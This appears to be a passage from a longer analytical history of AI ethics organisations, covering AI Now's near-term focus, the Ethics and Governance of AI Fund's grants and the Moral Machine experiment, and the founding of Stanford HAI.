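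Designers had developed a more thorough response, which Crawford and Calo called "values in design". Before building a system, designers identify the people it will affect, ask them about matters such as privacy or the environment, and try to respect the answers in the design. Crawford and Calo wanted AI developers to do this more often. The weakness of this approach is that it usually assumes someone will build the system. For instance, a focus group might improve a program that predicts crime without discussing whether the police should have one.

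The remaining approach, thought experiments, had dominated public debate. In the most popular one, a highly intelligent system rules over people or destroys them, a scenario for which Crawford and Calo cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The other was the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle from 1967 in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five workers to one where it will kill one. Commentators had applied the puzzle to driverless cars, which might have to choose whom to hit, and MIT researchers were turning it into an online experiment.

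Crawford and Calo thought that machine takeovers and car crashes both gave people too narrow a view of the moral questions, because both draw attention to what a machine will decide at one dramatic moment and away from the people who chose to build and use it. They raised several questions about driverless cars that the trolley problem does not help answer: whether the money would be better spent on public transport, how safe a car should be before it is allowed on the road, who should test this, and what the cars would do to congestion, the environment and jobs.

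The grouping is fair to the trolley problem, which philosophers designed to leave out everything except the choice, but less fair to Bostrom, who was predicting what certain machines would do. In 2016 he had little evidence from actual systems, so scepticism was reasonable, but calling his prediction a thought experiment doesn't settle whether it is correct.

Crawford and Calo were also more moderate than their reputation suggests. They called compliance, values in design and thought experiments valuable but insufficient, even in combination, and they did not ask anyone to stop thinking about superintelligence. The blunter claim that fears about the future are distracting researchers from real risks appears in the summary line above the article and in Crawford's earlier writing for the New York Times.

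### Social-systems analysis

Crawford and Calo proposed a fourth approach, social-systems analysis, in which researchers would consider the possible effects of an AI system on everyone involved, at every stage from the first idea to regulation. Researchers would need philosophy, law, sociology and anthropology as well as computer science.

One of their examples comes from a 2015 paper by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, about a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. The program worked well in most situations, but it classified patients with asthma as safe to send home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, so the records rarely listed them as needing further care later.

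A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose 30 in every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would develop complications at home, but intensive care reduces this to 5, and the figure for all other pneumonia patients is 10. The records will then show fewer complications among patients with asthma, so a program trained on them will treat asthma as protective. If doctors follow its predictions and send these patients home, their complication rate will rise from 5 to 30 in every 100.

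Programmers who discover the error can delete what the program has learned about asthma, but they may not notice the same error in other conditions that doctors already treat urgently. A social-systems analyst would examine the hospital's guidelines to find out which patients get special treatment, as well as insurance policies, which also shape the records. For example, a patient whose insurance won't pay for a long stay may go home early and fall ill there. If he never returns to that hospital, he will appear in its records as a success.

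The asthma example shows that someone has to know how the hospital works to see why the prediction is wrong, because the data alone don't explain it. It doesn't show that only social scientists can catch such errors, since Caruana's team found the problem by technical means, using models whose workings a doctor can read.

Police in Chicago used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. According to a study that Crawford and Calo cite, the algorithm made the people it identified more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Better predictions might not have helped, because the data depended on where the police had patrolled and whom they had stopped. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to ask residents how the police had treated their neighbourhood and to compare the answers with police records and the findings of oversight bodies. They also wanted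 to know whether the police used similar techniques to predict which officers would commit misconduct or violence.

This method is still rather vague. Nobody can think through all the effects of a technology on everyone, and Crawford and Calo did not explain how to decide which effects matter most or when to stop looking. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) is a little more specific. It describes a mixture of quantitative and qualitative research, in which investigators take the technical system apart and also study it in use. That requires a system to study, which favours deployed AI. But Crawford and Calo's original proposal begins with the first idea for a system, so researchers could in principle apply it to a company's plans for superintelligence, and the method alone didn't oblige AI Now to leave the subject out.

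### A place in a White House series

The scope of AI Now also had a more practical origin in a series of White House workshops. According to *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (Bender, 2016), the Obama administration promised four public workshops on the benefits and risks of AI, each with an academic or non-profit partner. The 3 May announcement mentioned both job losses and the difficulty of predicting and controlling the technology. Crawford and Calo helped organise the series.

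Sources differ on whether there were four workshops or five. GeekWire reported events in Seattle, Washington and Pittsburgh before the one in New York, and Crawford and Calo name the same four cities. The White House's final report lists five because it includes a session at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, held at Stanford in June. The series as announced therefore had four workshops, and New York's was the last on either count.

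The organisers had divided the subject between the cities. The Pittsburgh workshop, at Carnegie Mellon University, covered safety and control. The New York workshop covered society and the economy, and its full title ended with the words "in the Near Term" (Furman 2016, *Is This Time Different?*). Jason Furman, Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, spoke there about whether AI would replace human labour in a way that earlier machines had not. Alicia Glen, a deputy mayor of New York, warned that AI could discriminate against people whether or not anyone intended it.

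Crawford and Whittaker chaired the event at New York University on 7 July 2016. The AI Now Institute says that 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public programme in the evening. The event's four themes were inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. The report that followed covered only the next ten years and was presented as a complement to the other workshops.

This reason for leaving out superintelligence differs from the one Crawford had given less than two weeks earlier. A researcher who treats the near term as one part of a shared programme can still want colleagues in Pittsburgh to succeed with the rest, whereas calling long-term risk a distraction implies that those colleagues should perhaps work on something else too. Crawford gave both reasons in 2016, and either was enough to justify a near-term workshop. By the time she and Whittaker turned the workshop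 into an institute, the series was over and Obama had left office. They kept the near-term scope anyway, which suggests that scheduling was not the only reason for it.

### What the institute meant by safety

After the institute launched in November 2017, Crawford and Whittaker ran it while keeping their jobs at Microsoft and at Google, where Whittaker had founded a research group. Whittaker and colleagues describe it as the first university research centre to focus specifically on AI's social significance. CFI had opened a year earlier and was already studying policy, trust and democracy, so the claim depends heavily on "specifically" excluding centres with a broader focus.

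The institute's early funding, such as the Ford Foundation's grant for a civil rights post, matched the same priorities. Past support from Microsoft Research and DeepMind doesn't seem to have stopped the institute from criticising the industry. In 2018 it asked companies to give up trade secrecy on software they sell to governments, and it criticised Google by name for planning a censored search engine for China. In its report that December, it also praised the previous month's walkout by 20,000 Google employees, which Whittaker had helped organise.

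Of the institute's four research areas, only "safety and critical infrastructure" might have included long-term risk. Whittaker and colleagues do not define the area, but their examples make it fairly clear that safety meant preventing deaths from faulty products that companies had released. They discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in March 2018, and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatments. They call driverless cars arguably AI's most straightforward danger to human safety outside the military.

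The Uber case also supports what Crawford and Calo had said about the trolley problem. The car failed to recognise a pedestrian, Uber had disabled its automatic emergency braking, the person behind the wheel was distracted, and Arizona had allowed testing with hardly any rules for what to do if something went wrong. The car did not have to choose between two victims, and even perfect moral principles programmed into it would not have saved the woman's life.

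### The annual reports

The institute published its 2017 report a month before the launch. The AI Now Institute (2017) mainly called for an end to "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine, in core public institutions such as the courts. Crawford and colleagues made ten recommendations, including testing systems for bias before release, monitoring them afterwards and tracking where training data comes from. When they use the words "long term" in these recommendations, they are discussing bias, which they thought no single technical fix would cure.

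AI Now gave priority to present problems even on the subject of jobs. Researchers estimated that machines could take over about a third of workplace tasks for most workers, and newspapers were predicting mass unemployment. Crawford and colleagues thought this deserved study, but that it was more urgent to examine the neglected question of how employers were already using software to watch, hire and dismiss people. In 2018 the institute went further and took up the writer Astra Taylor's argument that predictions of automation weaken workers, who can hardly demand better pay if they expect a machine to replace them. A former head of McDonald's had blamed the company's new ordering kiosks on the campaign for higher wages, yet its flagship restaurant in Chicago reopened with more staff than it had before the kiosks arrived. Taylor's argument resembles the distraction argument, but adds that exaggerated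 claims about future machines can be useful to employers now.

The 2018 report has many examples of harm. Tammy Dobbs, a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy, was receiving 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 an assessor arrived with a new algorithm, which cut this to 32 hours without explanation. Hundreds of other people with disabilities had similar cuts. Their lawyers eventually persuaded a court that the program was erroneous and unconstitutional, but by then much of the damage had been done. In Houston, teachers sued over software that their school district used to decide whom to promote or dismiss, and no one in the district could explain how it reached its results.

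These cases are strong evidence that present harms were real, and that a small error can injure many people once a government applies it to everyone, but they are not evidence about superintelligence. Not all the report's figures are reliable. Whittaker and colleagues say that Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested, with an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white ones. But about a fifth of Congress's 535 voting members were non-white at the time, so a 40% error rate would mean more than 40 false matches among them alone. The American Civil Liberties Union, which ran the test, found that nearly 40% of the false matches were of non-white members. That implies an error rate of about 10% for them and 4% for white members, which is still a large difference.

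The report is better on what fairness means. Computer scientists had proposed several mathematical definitions, and two of the most natural usually conflict. *Calibration* requires a risk score to mean the same thing for every group. *Classification parity* requires the software to make errors at the same rate in every group. Suppose that a court's software labels people as high or low risk, and that in both group A and group B, 60% of those with the high label go on to reoffend and 10% of those with the low label do. The labels are calibrated. But suppose also that half of group A reoffends, and only a fifth of group B:

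| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk but will not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A law-abiding member of group A is over six times as likely to get the wrong label. The designers could equalise the errors, but then the same label would mean different things for the two groups. They can't use mathematics to decide which kind of fairness to prefer. A social-systems analyst would also ask where the figure of one half came from. If the police watch group A more closely, they will catch more of its offenders, and the software will treat this as a fact about the group. The authors say that even an accurate, unbiased crime-forecasting program would be unfair if the police used it to harass people.

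Two other parts of the report come closer to long-term risk. Whittaker and colleagues feared that AI would let governments monitor whole populations, as China was already doing to the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and would concentrate this power in very few hands. Some researchers on existential risk worry about the same technology because a dictatorship that could detect all opposition might last indefinitely. Whittaker and colleagues were concerned with the rights of people alive today and did not discuss whether such a regime could become permanent.

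AI Now also opposed general regulation of AI. It argued that a national AI safety body would lack the necessary expertise, so the agencies that already oversee medicine, transport or welfare should each regulate AI in their own field, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. This makes sense for software that calculates home care, but works less well for a system that can do many kinds of tasks, since an aviation regulator has no reason to test whether such a system would resist being switched off. Few people needed to worry about this in 2018, but it shows that the institute's choice of subject also affected its advice to governments.

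The *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe et al., 2019) focused on people organising against harmful AI, such as tenants who opposed facial recognition in their buildings. It made 12 recommendations about uses of AI that widen inequality.

### The two levels

AI Now's position on long-term risk is best classified as "argued against", though the early evidence is a little indirect. Crawford called long-term risk a distraction before the institute existed, and she was speaking for herself, but she founded the institute on the same priorities. Whittaker and colleagues adopted her proposal from the article in which she and Calo had criticised the attention to a robot apocalypse. The main text of the 2018 report does not mention superintelligence or existential risk, so someone counting only the institute's official publications from its first years might choose "absent".

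When the AI Now Institute wrote about ethics, it meant the conduct of people rather than the morality of machines. In 2017 it discussed professional codes, how to enforce them, and who should be accountable for autonomous weapons. By 2018 the institute had become suspicious of the word "ethics" itself. It cited an experiment in which instructing engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions, and it feared that companies would publish principles to avoid laws. The 2018 report did not discuss whether a machine could have moral standing.

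Crawford and Calo had objected that "kill decisions" by cars were too narrow a way to think about ethics. Machine morality, the question of whether machines should make moral decisions, is therefore also labeled "argued against". The evidence for this label is weaker because they objected to one popular example, which they still thought had some value, and their objection did not cover the rights of machines.

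### The argument after 2023

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who succeeded AI Now's founders as its leaders, made the institute's position on long-term risk clear in November 2023, just after the British government held an international summit on AI safety. In "The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon", an article in *The Atlantic*, they objected that politicians and company executives were discussing human extinction while AI was already doing economic and physical harm, especially to the most vulnerable people.

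In 2024 West and Whittaker made a more specific version of the argument with Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. They said that concern among governments and companies that AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from how armed forces were already using AI, such as for surveillance and choosing targets. This claim is easier to assess than Crawford's original one because the same officials divide their attention between the two subjects. It is also harder to describe as a choice between speculation and people's lives, since war and terrorism can both kill on a large scale.

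The institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treats artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) as a mythology that benefits the companies trying to build it. In 2016 Crawford mostly complained that people were worrying about the wrong thing, while her successors focused more on who gained from those worries and the hopes that accompany them.

In 2016 most of the firms that sold risk scores to courts were not hoping to build superintelligence, so a researcher could study them and ignore the companies that were. By 2025 a few large companies were selling general-purpose AI to hospitals, schools and armies while promising that its successors would surpass human beings. Kak and West could now criticise the products and the promises together, but it had become harder to study deployed systems without forming a view on how capable they were likely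 to become.

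## The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund: public-interest grants and the Moral Machine experiment

In July 2017 the Fund gave money to both CFI, whose founders had put long-term safety at its core, and AI Now, whose co-founder had called worries about superintelligence a distraction. The Fund's donors could support both without taking a side, but nearly all the work they chose to fund concerned AI that people were already using or soon would be.

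### Skynet in the headlines

In January 2017, several news sites presented the Fund as a defence against hostile machines. Inverse's *LinkedIn's Co-Founder Wants to Stop Bad A.I. From Taking Over* joked that keeping humanity out of the Matrix would cost money. IBTimes UK's *Tech billionaires create $27m research fund to protect humanity from harmful AI* promised protection from "destructive" AI. Futurism's *Industry Giants Are Devoting Millions to Make a Moral AI* assured readers that Skynet, the network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, wasn't coming.

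The donors had announced something much less dramatic. Omidyar Network gave as examples of AI's influence the news people see, the loans they qualify for and the jobs they do. The donors then listed five questions the Fund might address:

- how to explain a complex field to the public
- how to build moral values into the design of technology
- what controls would reduce AI's harm to society and increase its benefits
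- how to leave engineers free to innovate while protecting the public interest
- how to involve more kinds of people in building AI and studying its effects

The question about controls is broad enough to include a catastrophe, but the donors put it under the heading of "accountable and fair AI". Hoffman's examples were education, transport, healthcare, criminal justice and the economy. Even the article in Inverse was mostly about racial bias, such as in a beauty contest judged by AI where 43 of the 44 winners were white.

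Still, the Fund had ties to people concerned with long-term risk. Hoffman had joined Musk and others in creating OpenAI in December 2015 (Johnson, 2017, *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*). The Fund's board was choosing expert advisers who would include Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (MIT News, *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*). Advisers could recommend work on superintelligence, but the foundations and the two host centres would govern the Fund.

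### How the Fund chose its grantees

The donors had the two host centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, help run the Fund and also gave them most of its money. In Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, the donors said they were not planning an open call for proposals. In October 2017 they set up a steering committee of 18 people, six of whom had votes. The committee hired Tim Hwang, who had led public policy on AI at Google, to direct the Fund.

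Etulain and colleagues say that the Fund's managers wanted to decide quickly, with a "Silicon Valley mindset" and little formal procedure. The two host centres received $14.5 million in annual grants, or 62% of the total. Another $8.1 million, about 35%, went to organisations that Hwang and the host centres found through their own contacts. An open competition distributed only the remaining $750,000, so a researcher whom none of these people knew had little chance of a grant, whatever the subject.

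The first round, in July 2017, totalled $7.6 million for nine organisations. Omidyar Network (2017) announced $5.9 million for the host centres and $1.7 million for the other seven, but did not break these amounts down by recipient. The table therefore uses the totals that Etulain and colleagues report for each recipient over the life of the Fund.

| Recipient | Purpose of the 2017 grant | Total from the Fund |
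|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Media and information quality, criminal justice, and driverless cars, jointly with the Media Lab | $8,314,773 |
| MIT Media Lab | The same three areas | $6,167,663 |
| AI Now, New York | Bias, data collection and healthcare, as AI enters critical infrastructure | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Brazil | Translating the international debate, studying AI in Latin America, and a symposium on inclusion | $280,021 |
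| CFI, Cambridge | Bringing lawyers and engineers together on interpretability | $252,291 |
| Data & Society, New York | Studies of the human labour hidden inside automated systems | $200,000 |
| Access Now, Brussels | Guidelines on the European Union's new data protection law | $200,000 |
| FAT ML, international | A research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | $166,714 |
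| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

CFI's grant is the most revealing because the Fund could have paid for its work on value alignment or self-improving machines, but chose interpretability, the study of whether people can understand why a system reached a particular result. Such research could also help people control a superintelligence, since it is hard to correct the goals of a machine that nobody understands. Omidyar Network gave a more immediate reason, which was that the European data protection law would come into force the following year.

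The Fund's staff liked this practical approach. In MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*, John Bracken of the Knight Foundation said that discussion of AI was "no longer a far-off, speculative thing", and that every grantee had to deliver results within twelve months. A group designing software to detect biased data can meet that deadline more easily than one working on machines that don't yet exist.

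### The later grants

The Fund later renamed itself the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and restated its scope as justice, information quality, and "autonomy and interaction". It described these as three of the most important "near-term" uses of AI. That wording excludes long-term risk more clearly than anything in the founding announcement, though it doesn't imply that the subject is unimportant.

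The Fund spent much of the new money on work about disinformation. Harvard's Shorenstein Center received $700,000 for research on media manipulation, and the University of Regina received $275,000 for experiments on why people share false news. The Fund also gave at least $400,000 to a 2021 online conference on investigating disinformation. The recipients included Hwang, who was no longer the Fund's director. The Fund's largest grant outside the host centres, $750,000, helped start The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies.

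In September 2018 the Fund opened a competition to anyone. But according to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI and the News*, applicants had to address one of four problems involving AI and journalism, so nobody could propose a study of superintelligence. More than 500 applied. The Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* lists the seven winners. The Seattle Times received $125,000 for a year of reporting on automation and work, and Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking group, received $75,000 to investigate automated decisions in Latin America. MuckRock ($150,000) and Legal Robot ($100,000) built tools for searching public records. The other three received $100,000 each: the City University of New York to train community journalists to examine AI systems, Tattle to help fact-checkers in India with rumours on WhatsApp, and the Rochester Institute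 of Technology to work on detecting fake video.

Some other grants went to places associated with long-term risk but paid for different work. The University of California, Berkeley, where Russell had his centre, received $400,000 for research on making algorithmic decisions fair and explicable. A Harvard programme on international law received $280,685 to study algorithms in war, including autonomous weapons. Its researchers mainly wanted to know how existing law applied to such weapons.

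### The grant to GovAI

The exception is a $250,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI in Oxford. Etulain and colleagues say that GovAI used the money to publish on the opinions and forecasts of AI experts, and that the Fund also paid for a survey of the public.

The description fits two papers that Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote from a survey of machine learning researchers in late 2019. One, *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports that the researchers collectively gave an even chance that by 2060 machines could do almost everything people can do, and that they were fairly optimistic about what this would mean for society. The other, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a strong majority wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

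Forecasting when human-level machines will arrive helps people plan for catastrophic risk, because those who expect such machines in ten years should prepare differently from those who expect them in a hundred. It is still a different task from studying how the machines might cause a catastrophe. GovAI's researchers worked at an institute devoted to the future of humanity and had long-term risk in mind, so their grant counts as funding for work on the subject, but it was only about 1% of the Fund's $23.3 million.

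### What Ito and Zittrain thought

Joi Ito, who directed the Media Lab and was one of the Fund's principals, discussed AI with Barack Obama in an October 2016 interview with *Wired*. Ito said a few people thought machines with general intelligence had a fairly high chance of arriving within ten years, but he thought such machines would take a dozen or two breakthroughs. He suggested watching for those breakthroughs, which would give people some warning. He also worried that many of the young men building AI hoped a general machine would spare them from dealing with messy politics.

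Ito was harsher in his 2017 essay *Resisting Reduction*. He described belief in the singularity as a religion whose followers had solved hard problems with computers and expected computation to solve everything else. He preferred to think of people and machines as one system, which he called "extended intelligence". He mainly criticized the hope that superintelligence would save humanity, but his argument also undermines the fear that it will destroy humanity, since both depend on machines improving very rapidly. The essay expressed his personal views, and the Fund did not adopt it as its position.

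Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor who co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, said at the launch that AI was moving "reasoning and judgment away from people", which could free them for better things or leave no one who understood big decisions. In a 2019 article for the *New Yorker* he called this lack of understanding intellectual debt. Doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and machine learning produces many more answers that no one can explain. Such an answer may be harmless on its own but can cause trouble when another system relies on it.

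Zittrain's worry applies even to systems that usually give correct answers, and it grows as they improve, because people then have less reason to check them. This makes it closer to CFI's concerns than AI Now's early reports were. But he worried about a gradual loss of understanding, which could happen without machines exceeding human intelligence or developing their own goals.

### The end of the money

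The Fund ended because it had spent its money, having never been an endowment. The Media Lab's grants covered 2017 and 2018, and the Berkman Klein Center's also covered 2019, when the number of active projects peaked at 32. The last award finished in 2022. In August 2021, The Miami Foundation, which held the money, hired the consultancy Caribou Digital to find out what the Fund had achieved.

In their evaluation, Etulain and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 39 grantees could point to a change in policy or in a company's practice. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts used part of its $500,000 to hire a policy lawyer, and credited him with helping to win seven local bans on face surveillance. Amazon adopted a test for bias that researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had developed with the Fund's support. Seven grantees reported no effect beyond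 the papers or prototypes they produced. Most of this evidence comes from the grantees, who had reason to overstate their effect, and only eight of the 37 that received a survey answered it.

The two host centres had hoped to bring researchers together, but Etulain and colleagues found little sustained collaboration even between the centres themselves. FAT ML was more successful. It grew from a small workshop into a permanent conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, where fairness researchers still meet.

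### The Moral Machine

The Fund's work on machine morality began with driverless cars. Iyad Rahwan's group at the Media Lab had been studying the subject before the Fund existed. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan reported that 76% of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would always protect its passengers. If everyone bought the car they preferred, more people would die than if all cars followed the rule they thought more moral.

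Rahwan's group launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. By early 2017 it had collected 2.5 million responses, and the Knight Foundation cited it as an example of what the Media Lab could do. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Edmond Awad and colleagues, presented the group's main results in *Nature* in October 2018. Members of the MIT team thank the Fund for its support in the acknowledgements, and Etulain and colleagues list the paper among the Fund's results. The money came from the Media Lab's general grant, so it is unclear how much the experiment cost.

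Visitors to the website saw pictures of 13 crashes. In each one, a driverless car could not stop and would kill one group of characters if it went straight ahead and another if it swerved. The visitor had to choose which. Awad and colleagues varied nine things:

- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- high or low social status
- fit or unfit
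- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- going straight or swerving

Each crash mixes several of these features. A visitor who saves two girls instead of one old man might care about age, sex or numbers. But the website varied the features at random over millions of crashes, so the other differences average out. The researchers could then compare how often visitors spared the young with how often they spared the old, and treat the difference as the effect of age.

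That gap was 49 percentage points, which means visitors spared the young about three times in four, since one side always died. The preference for saving more lives was about as strong, and the preference for saving people over pets was somewhat stronger. Visitors also favoured lawful pedestrians and people of high status, by roughly 35 points each. Their preferences for the fit, for women, for pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car go straight were much weaker. Among individual characters, they spared babies in pushchairs most often, and they spared dogs more often than criminals.

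### Differences between countries

The website collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster was mainly Latin America, along with France and some countries France had influenced.

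The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also cared less about saving people over pets, and more about saving women. People in countries with strong institutions, such as Finland and Japan, were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally than people in Nigeria or Pakistan. Responses also varied with economic inequality. Finns hardly distinguished between an executive and a homeless person, while Colombians tended to save the executive.

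These correlations are suggestive, but they don't prove that institutions or inequality shape moral judgment. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to university. In a poor country, such people may be very different from the rest of the population. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this and warned policymakers not to treat the results as a definitive account of what a society wants. They were somewhat reassured that their clusters resembled cultural groupings other researchers had found by different methods.

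The group's next large study showed more agreement. In 2020 Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem. 81% would divert a trolley from five people toward one, but only 51% would push a man in front of it to save the five. People in every country found the push harder to accept, though the share who would do it varied by country.

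### Crashes that never happen

Crawford and Calo had already objected in 2016 that trolley problems leave out the people who decide whether to build self-driving cars. Other critics objected to the experiment's design because a real car rarely has only two options and can't know that one group will certainly die or that a pedestrian is a doctor. Awad and colleagues conceded that they had removed these uncertainties to keep the experiment manageable.

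Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan gave a better answer in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019). They agreed that a car may never face a clear-cut choice between two victims, but argued that its makers still distribute risk between groups of people. A bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some large cars, protects those inside but makes collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. Driving software also distributes risk whenever it sets how much room the car leaves a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other.

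Suppose a manufacturer has to choose where its cars drive in the lane. With one setting, 10 passengers and 20 cyclists will die each year. With the other, which keeps the cars further from cyclists and nearer to lorries, 14 passengers and 14 cyclists will die. The second setting saves two lives overall but kills four more of the manufacturer's customers. The engineers have to make a moral decision even though no car ever chooses between two people. This argument works well for choices between passengers and cyclists, or between more deaths and fewer, but much less well for questions about executives and criminals, whom a car has no reason to identify.

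The forced choice may also have distorted the answers. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *Nature* that when people could ask for everyone to be treated equally, most did. Moral Machine visitors had no such option. They could have ignored age by always letting the car go straight, but evidently most did not. The two results are compatible if people believe in equality as a rule but abandon it when they see a child and an old man in front of the same car. If so, a government would have to decide which judgment to respect, and the experiment cannot help with that decision.

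### Preferences and ethics

The deeper objection is that a poll cannot discover what is right, because a majority may be prejudiced. The preference for saving people of high status looks very much like a prejudice. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques also argued in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that a car's software is a policy, which people don't evaluate when they judge one crash at a time. Someone might save a child instead of a pensioner in a single emergency and still be horrified by a law that made every street more dangerous for old people.

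Awad and colleagues argued that even a perfect set of rules would be useless if people found it so offensive that they refused to buy the cars or allow them on the road. They did not claim that the public should settle the matter, only that regulators need to know where they will meet resistance, if only to prepare a better explanation. This is a sensible defence of collecting the data, but it is more modest than the idea of building public intuitions into the machines, which the Fund had listed among its questions.

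Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in June 2017 that cars must put human life before animals, as most Moral Machine visitors preferred, but must not distinguish between people by age, as most visitors did. According to Etulain and colleagues, the Media Lab reported that a member of the commission had called the lab's research important to the drafting. The commission finished more than a year before the paper in *Nature* appeared, so it could only have used the website or earlier work. If the research did influence the commission, it did not lead the commission to adopt the majority's preference on age.

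### The same dilemmas for language models

Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto later put the Moral Machine's questions to 52 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2025). The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The researchers turned the crashes into written descriptions and analysed the answers as Awad and colleagues had. Commercial models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came fairly close to human preferences. Newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. Many models also applied a principle more rigidly than people do, for instance by nearly always saving the larger group.

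In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated the dilemmas into more than 100 languages and compared the answers of 19 models with those of people from countries where each language is spoken. How well a model matched human preferences varied considerably by language. A company that checked its model only in English could therefore miss a different pattern of choices in another language.

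Both studies share the weaknesses of the original. The Moral Machine's respondents were mostly young, educated men, and they favored sparing executives over homeless people, so a model that matches their answers more closely isn't always better. A model's written answers also don't show what it would do if it were steering a car.

### The Fund's two levels

Machine morality was a stated purpose of the Fund. The donors asked at the start how to make moral values central to the design of technology, and the Initiative later asked how to integrate the public's moral intuitions into autonomous systems "on a technical level". They also funded such work, as with the Moral Machine. The Fund's purpose covered whether machines can or should make moral decisions, but neither question mentions the moral standing of machines.

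The Fund's only work on that subject was a small project it funded. Etulain and colleagues list among its publications *AI as a Moral Right-Holder*, a chapter by the philosophers John Basl and Joseph Bowen. The chapter argues that only a being with interests can have rights, and that the AI systems of the time had none because nothing could go well or badly for them. Basl and Bowen were less sure about future systems, since it might be very hard to tell whether a machine had acquired interests.

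Long-term risk also counts as a funded project here, because of the $250,000 grant to GovAI. It was never a stated purpose of the Fund, and without that grant it would probably count as a topic of individual staff, because Ito discussed it outside his work for the Fund. His scepticism does not justify the classification "argued against". The donors preferred problems on which their grantees could make progress within a year, but nothing in their announcements suggests that they thought others should stop working on other problems.

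## Stanford HAI: human-centred AI and its place for long-term risk

The Fund gave its money away and closed, whereas HAI's founders wanted a permanent institute that would build AI as well as study its effects. They included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had run Stanford's AI laboratory, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and logician who was the university's provost until 2017.

Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), an essay published the day before the institute's launch, describes how it began. In the summer of 2016, when Etchemendy was buying the house next to Li's back yard, she told him she was troubled that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. Few were philosophers, historians or behavioural scientists, she said, and very few were women or members of underrepresented groups. As provost, Etchemendy had encouraged humanities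 scholars to use technology, and Li wanted the humanities to influence technology in return. The essay's title refers to a gate he later built in the fence between their houses.

Kate Crawford made a similar complaint about the people behind AI in the New York Times that June. She wanted more scrutiny of the companies and governments using AI, whereas Li mainly wanted to change who built it. In Stanford Magazine's *New Institute Prompts Focus on People-Friendly AI* (2019), Li compared AI to scissors, which were designed for right-handed people for thousands of years. Her more serious examples were face recognition that failed on dark skin and biased software for parole hearings and loans.

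### What the three principles could cover

Li and Etchemendy gave the institute three principles. Its researchers would study and forecast AI's impact on people and guide development accordingly. They would design AI to augment people instead of replacing them. They would also develop "intelligence as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence", drawing on neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science.

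The first principle could easily cover long-term risk, since human extinction would be an impact on people, and Seth Baum used fault trees to try to forecast it. But the harms in the founders' essay are inequality, bias, privacy violations, products released without proper safety tests, and employers replacing workers.

The second principle is mostly about jobs. Etchemendy's example was a bank whose analysts used to check a tiny random sample of transactions for money laundering. Software now scans every transaction and passes the suspicious ones to the same analysts, whose work has become more interesting. This keeps people in charge, which would matter even more with very capable machines. However, the analysts no longer see what the software lets through, so they may not notice if it consistently misses some kinds of laundering.

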